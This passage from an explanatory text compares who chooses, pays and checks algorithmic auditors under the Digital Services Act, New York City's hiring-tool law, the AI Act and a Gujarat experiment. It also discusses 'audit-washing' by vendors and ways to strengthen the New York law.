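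The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to commission an audit at least once a year. Raji and colleagues criticised the original proposal for calling auditors independent when the platform chose and paid them. The final Act keeps this arrangement but adds some protections. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell it any in the 12 months after. The fee cannot depend on the result, and the same firm cannot audit a platform for more than ten years in a row.

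| | Gujarat experiment | New York City's law | Digital Services Act | AI Act, with a notified body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | Employer or vendor | Platform | Provider |
| Who pays | A central fund | Employer or vendor | Platform | Provider |
| Main check on the auditor | Repeat measurements | Rules on financial interests and involvement with the tool | Rules on other services, fees and length of service | Designation by a national authority |
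| What can follow a bad result | The regulator can penalise the plant | Nothing under this law | The platform must act on the recommendations or explain why not | The provider cannot use this approval to sell the system |

The European rules address some of the problems that Raji and colleagues identified, especially the sale of other services, but their ten-year limit is generous given the evidence that auditors become more lenient with clients they know. None of the three laws uses random assignment or a central fund, the two features of the Gujarat experiment that most directly prevent a company from rewarding a lenient auditor.

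### Audit-washing and the case for a weak law

Critics use the term *audit-washing* for superficial audits that make a company look more accountable than it is. Gerchick and colleagues found several examples in New York. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, showed every result in green. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" various standards, even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published report in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

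A company can also use a favourable result to distract from a different problem. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed its software was 100% accurate for all demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if true, this would not address the lawsuits over how the company obtained its photographs of faces.

Some of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed nevertheless defended New York's law as a start. One compared it to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to be made before the others. Another said that the law had made clients think about responsible AI and document their systems. Clients who at first denied that their tools could be biased sometimes accepted this after seeing the results. Most of this evidence comes from people who earn money from audits, but a company could plausibly learn something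 from having to collect the data for the first time.

The law also made it possible for Gerchick and colleagues to compare 116 audits and discover how often demographic data is missing. Future lawmakers can now see that they need to define the data, the comparison group and the auditor's independence more carefully. But according to *Null Compliance*, researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination against applicants, increased it or had no effect.

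A weak law builds useful auditing capacity only if someone later strengthens it. Otherwise, auditors may get better at producing cheap tables of ratios, and employers may get used to buying them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive of audits in a standard format, which would let the city and outside researchers compare results and notice missing renewals. The city could also require employers to register every hiring tool they use and briefly explain why they consider any of them exempt. It could then check a random sample of the claimed exemptions instead of waiting for complaints from applicants, who may not know the software exists.
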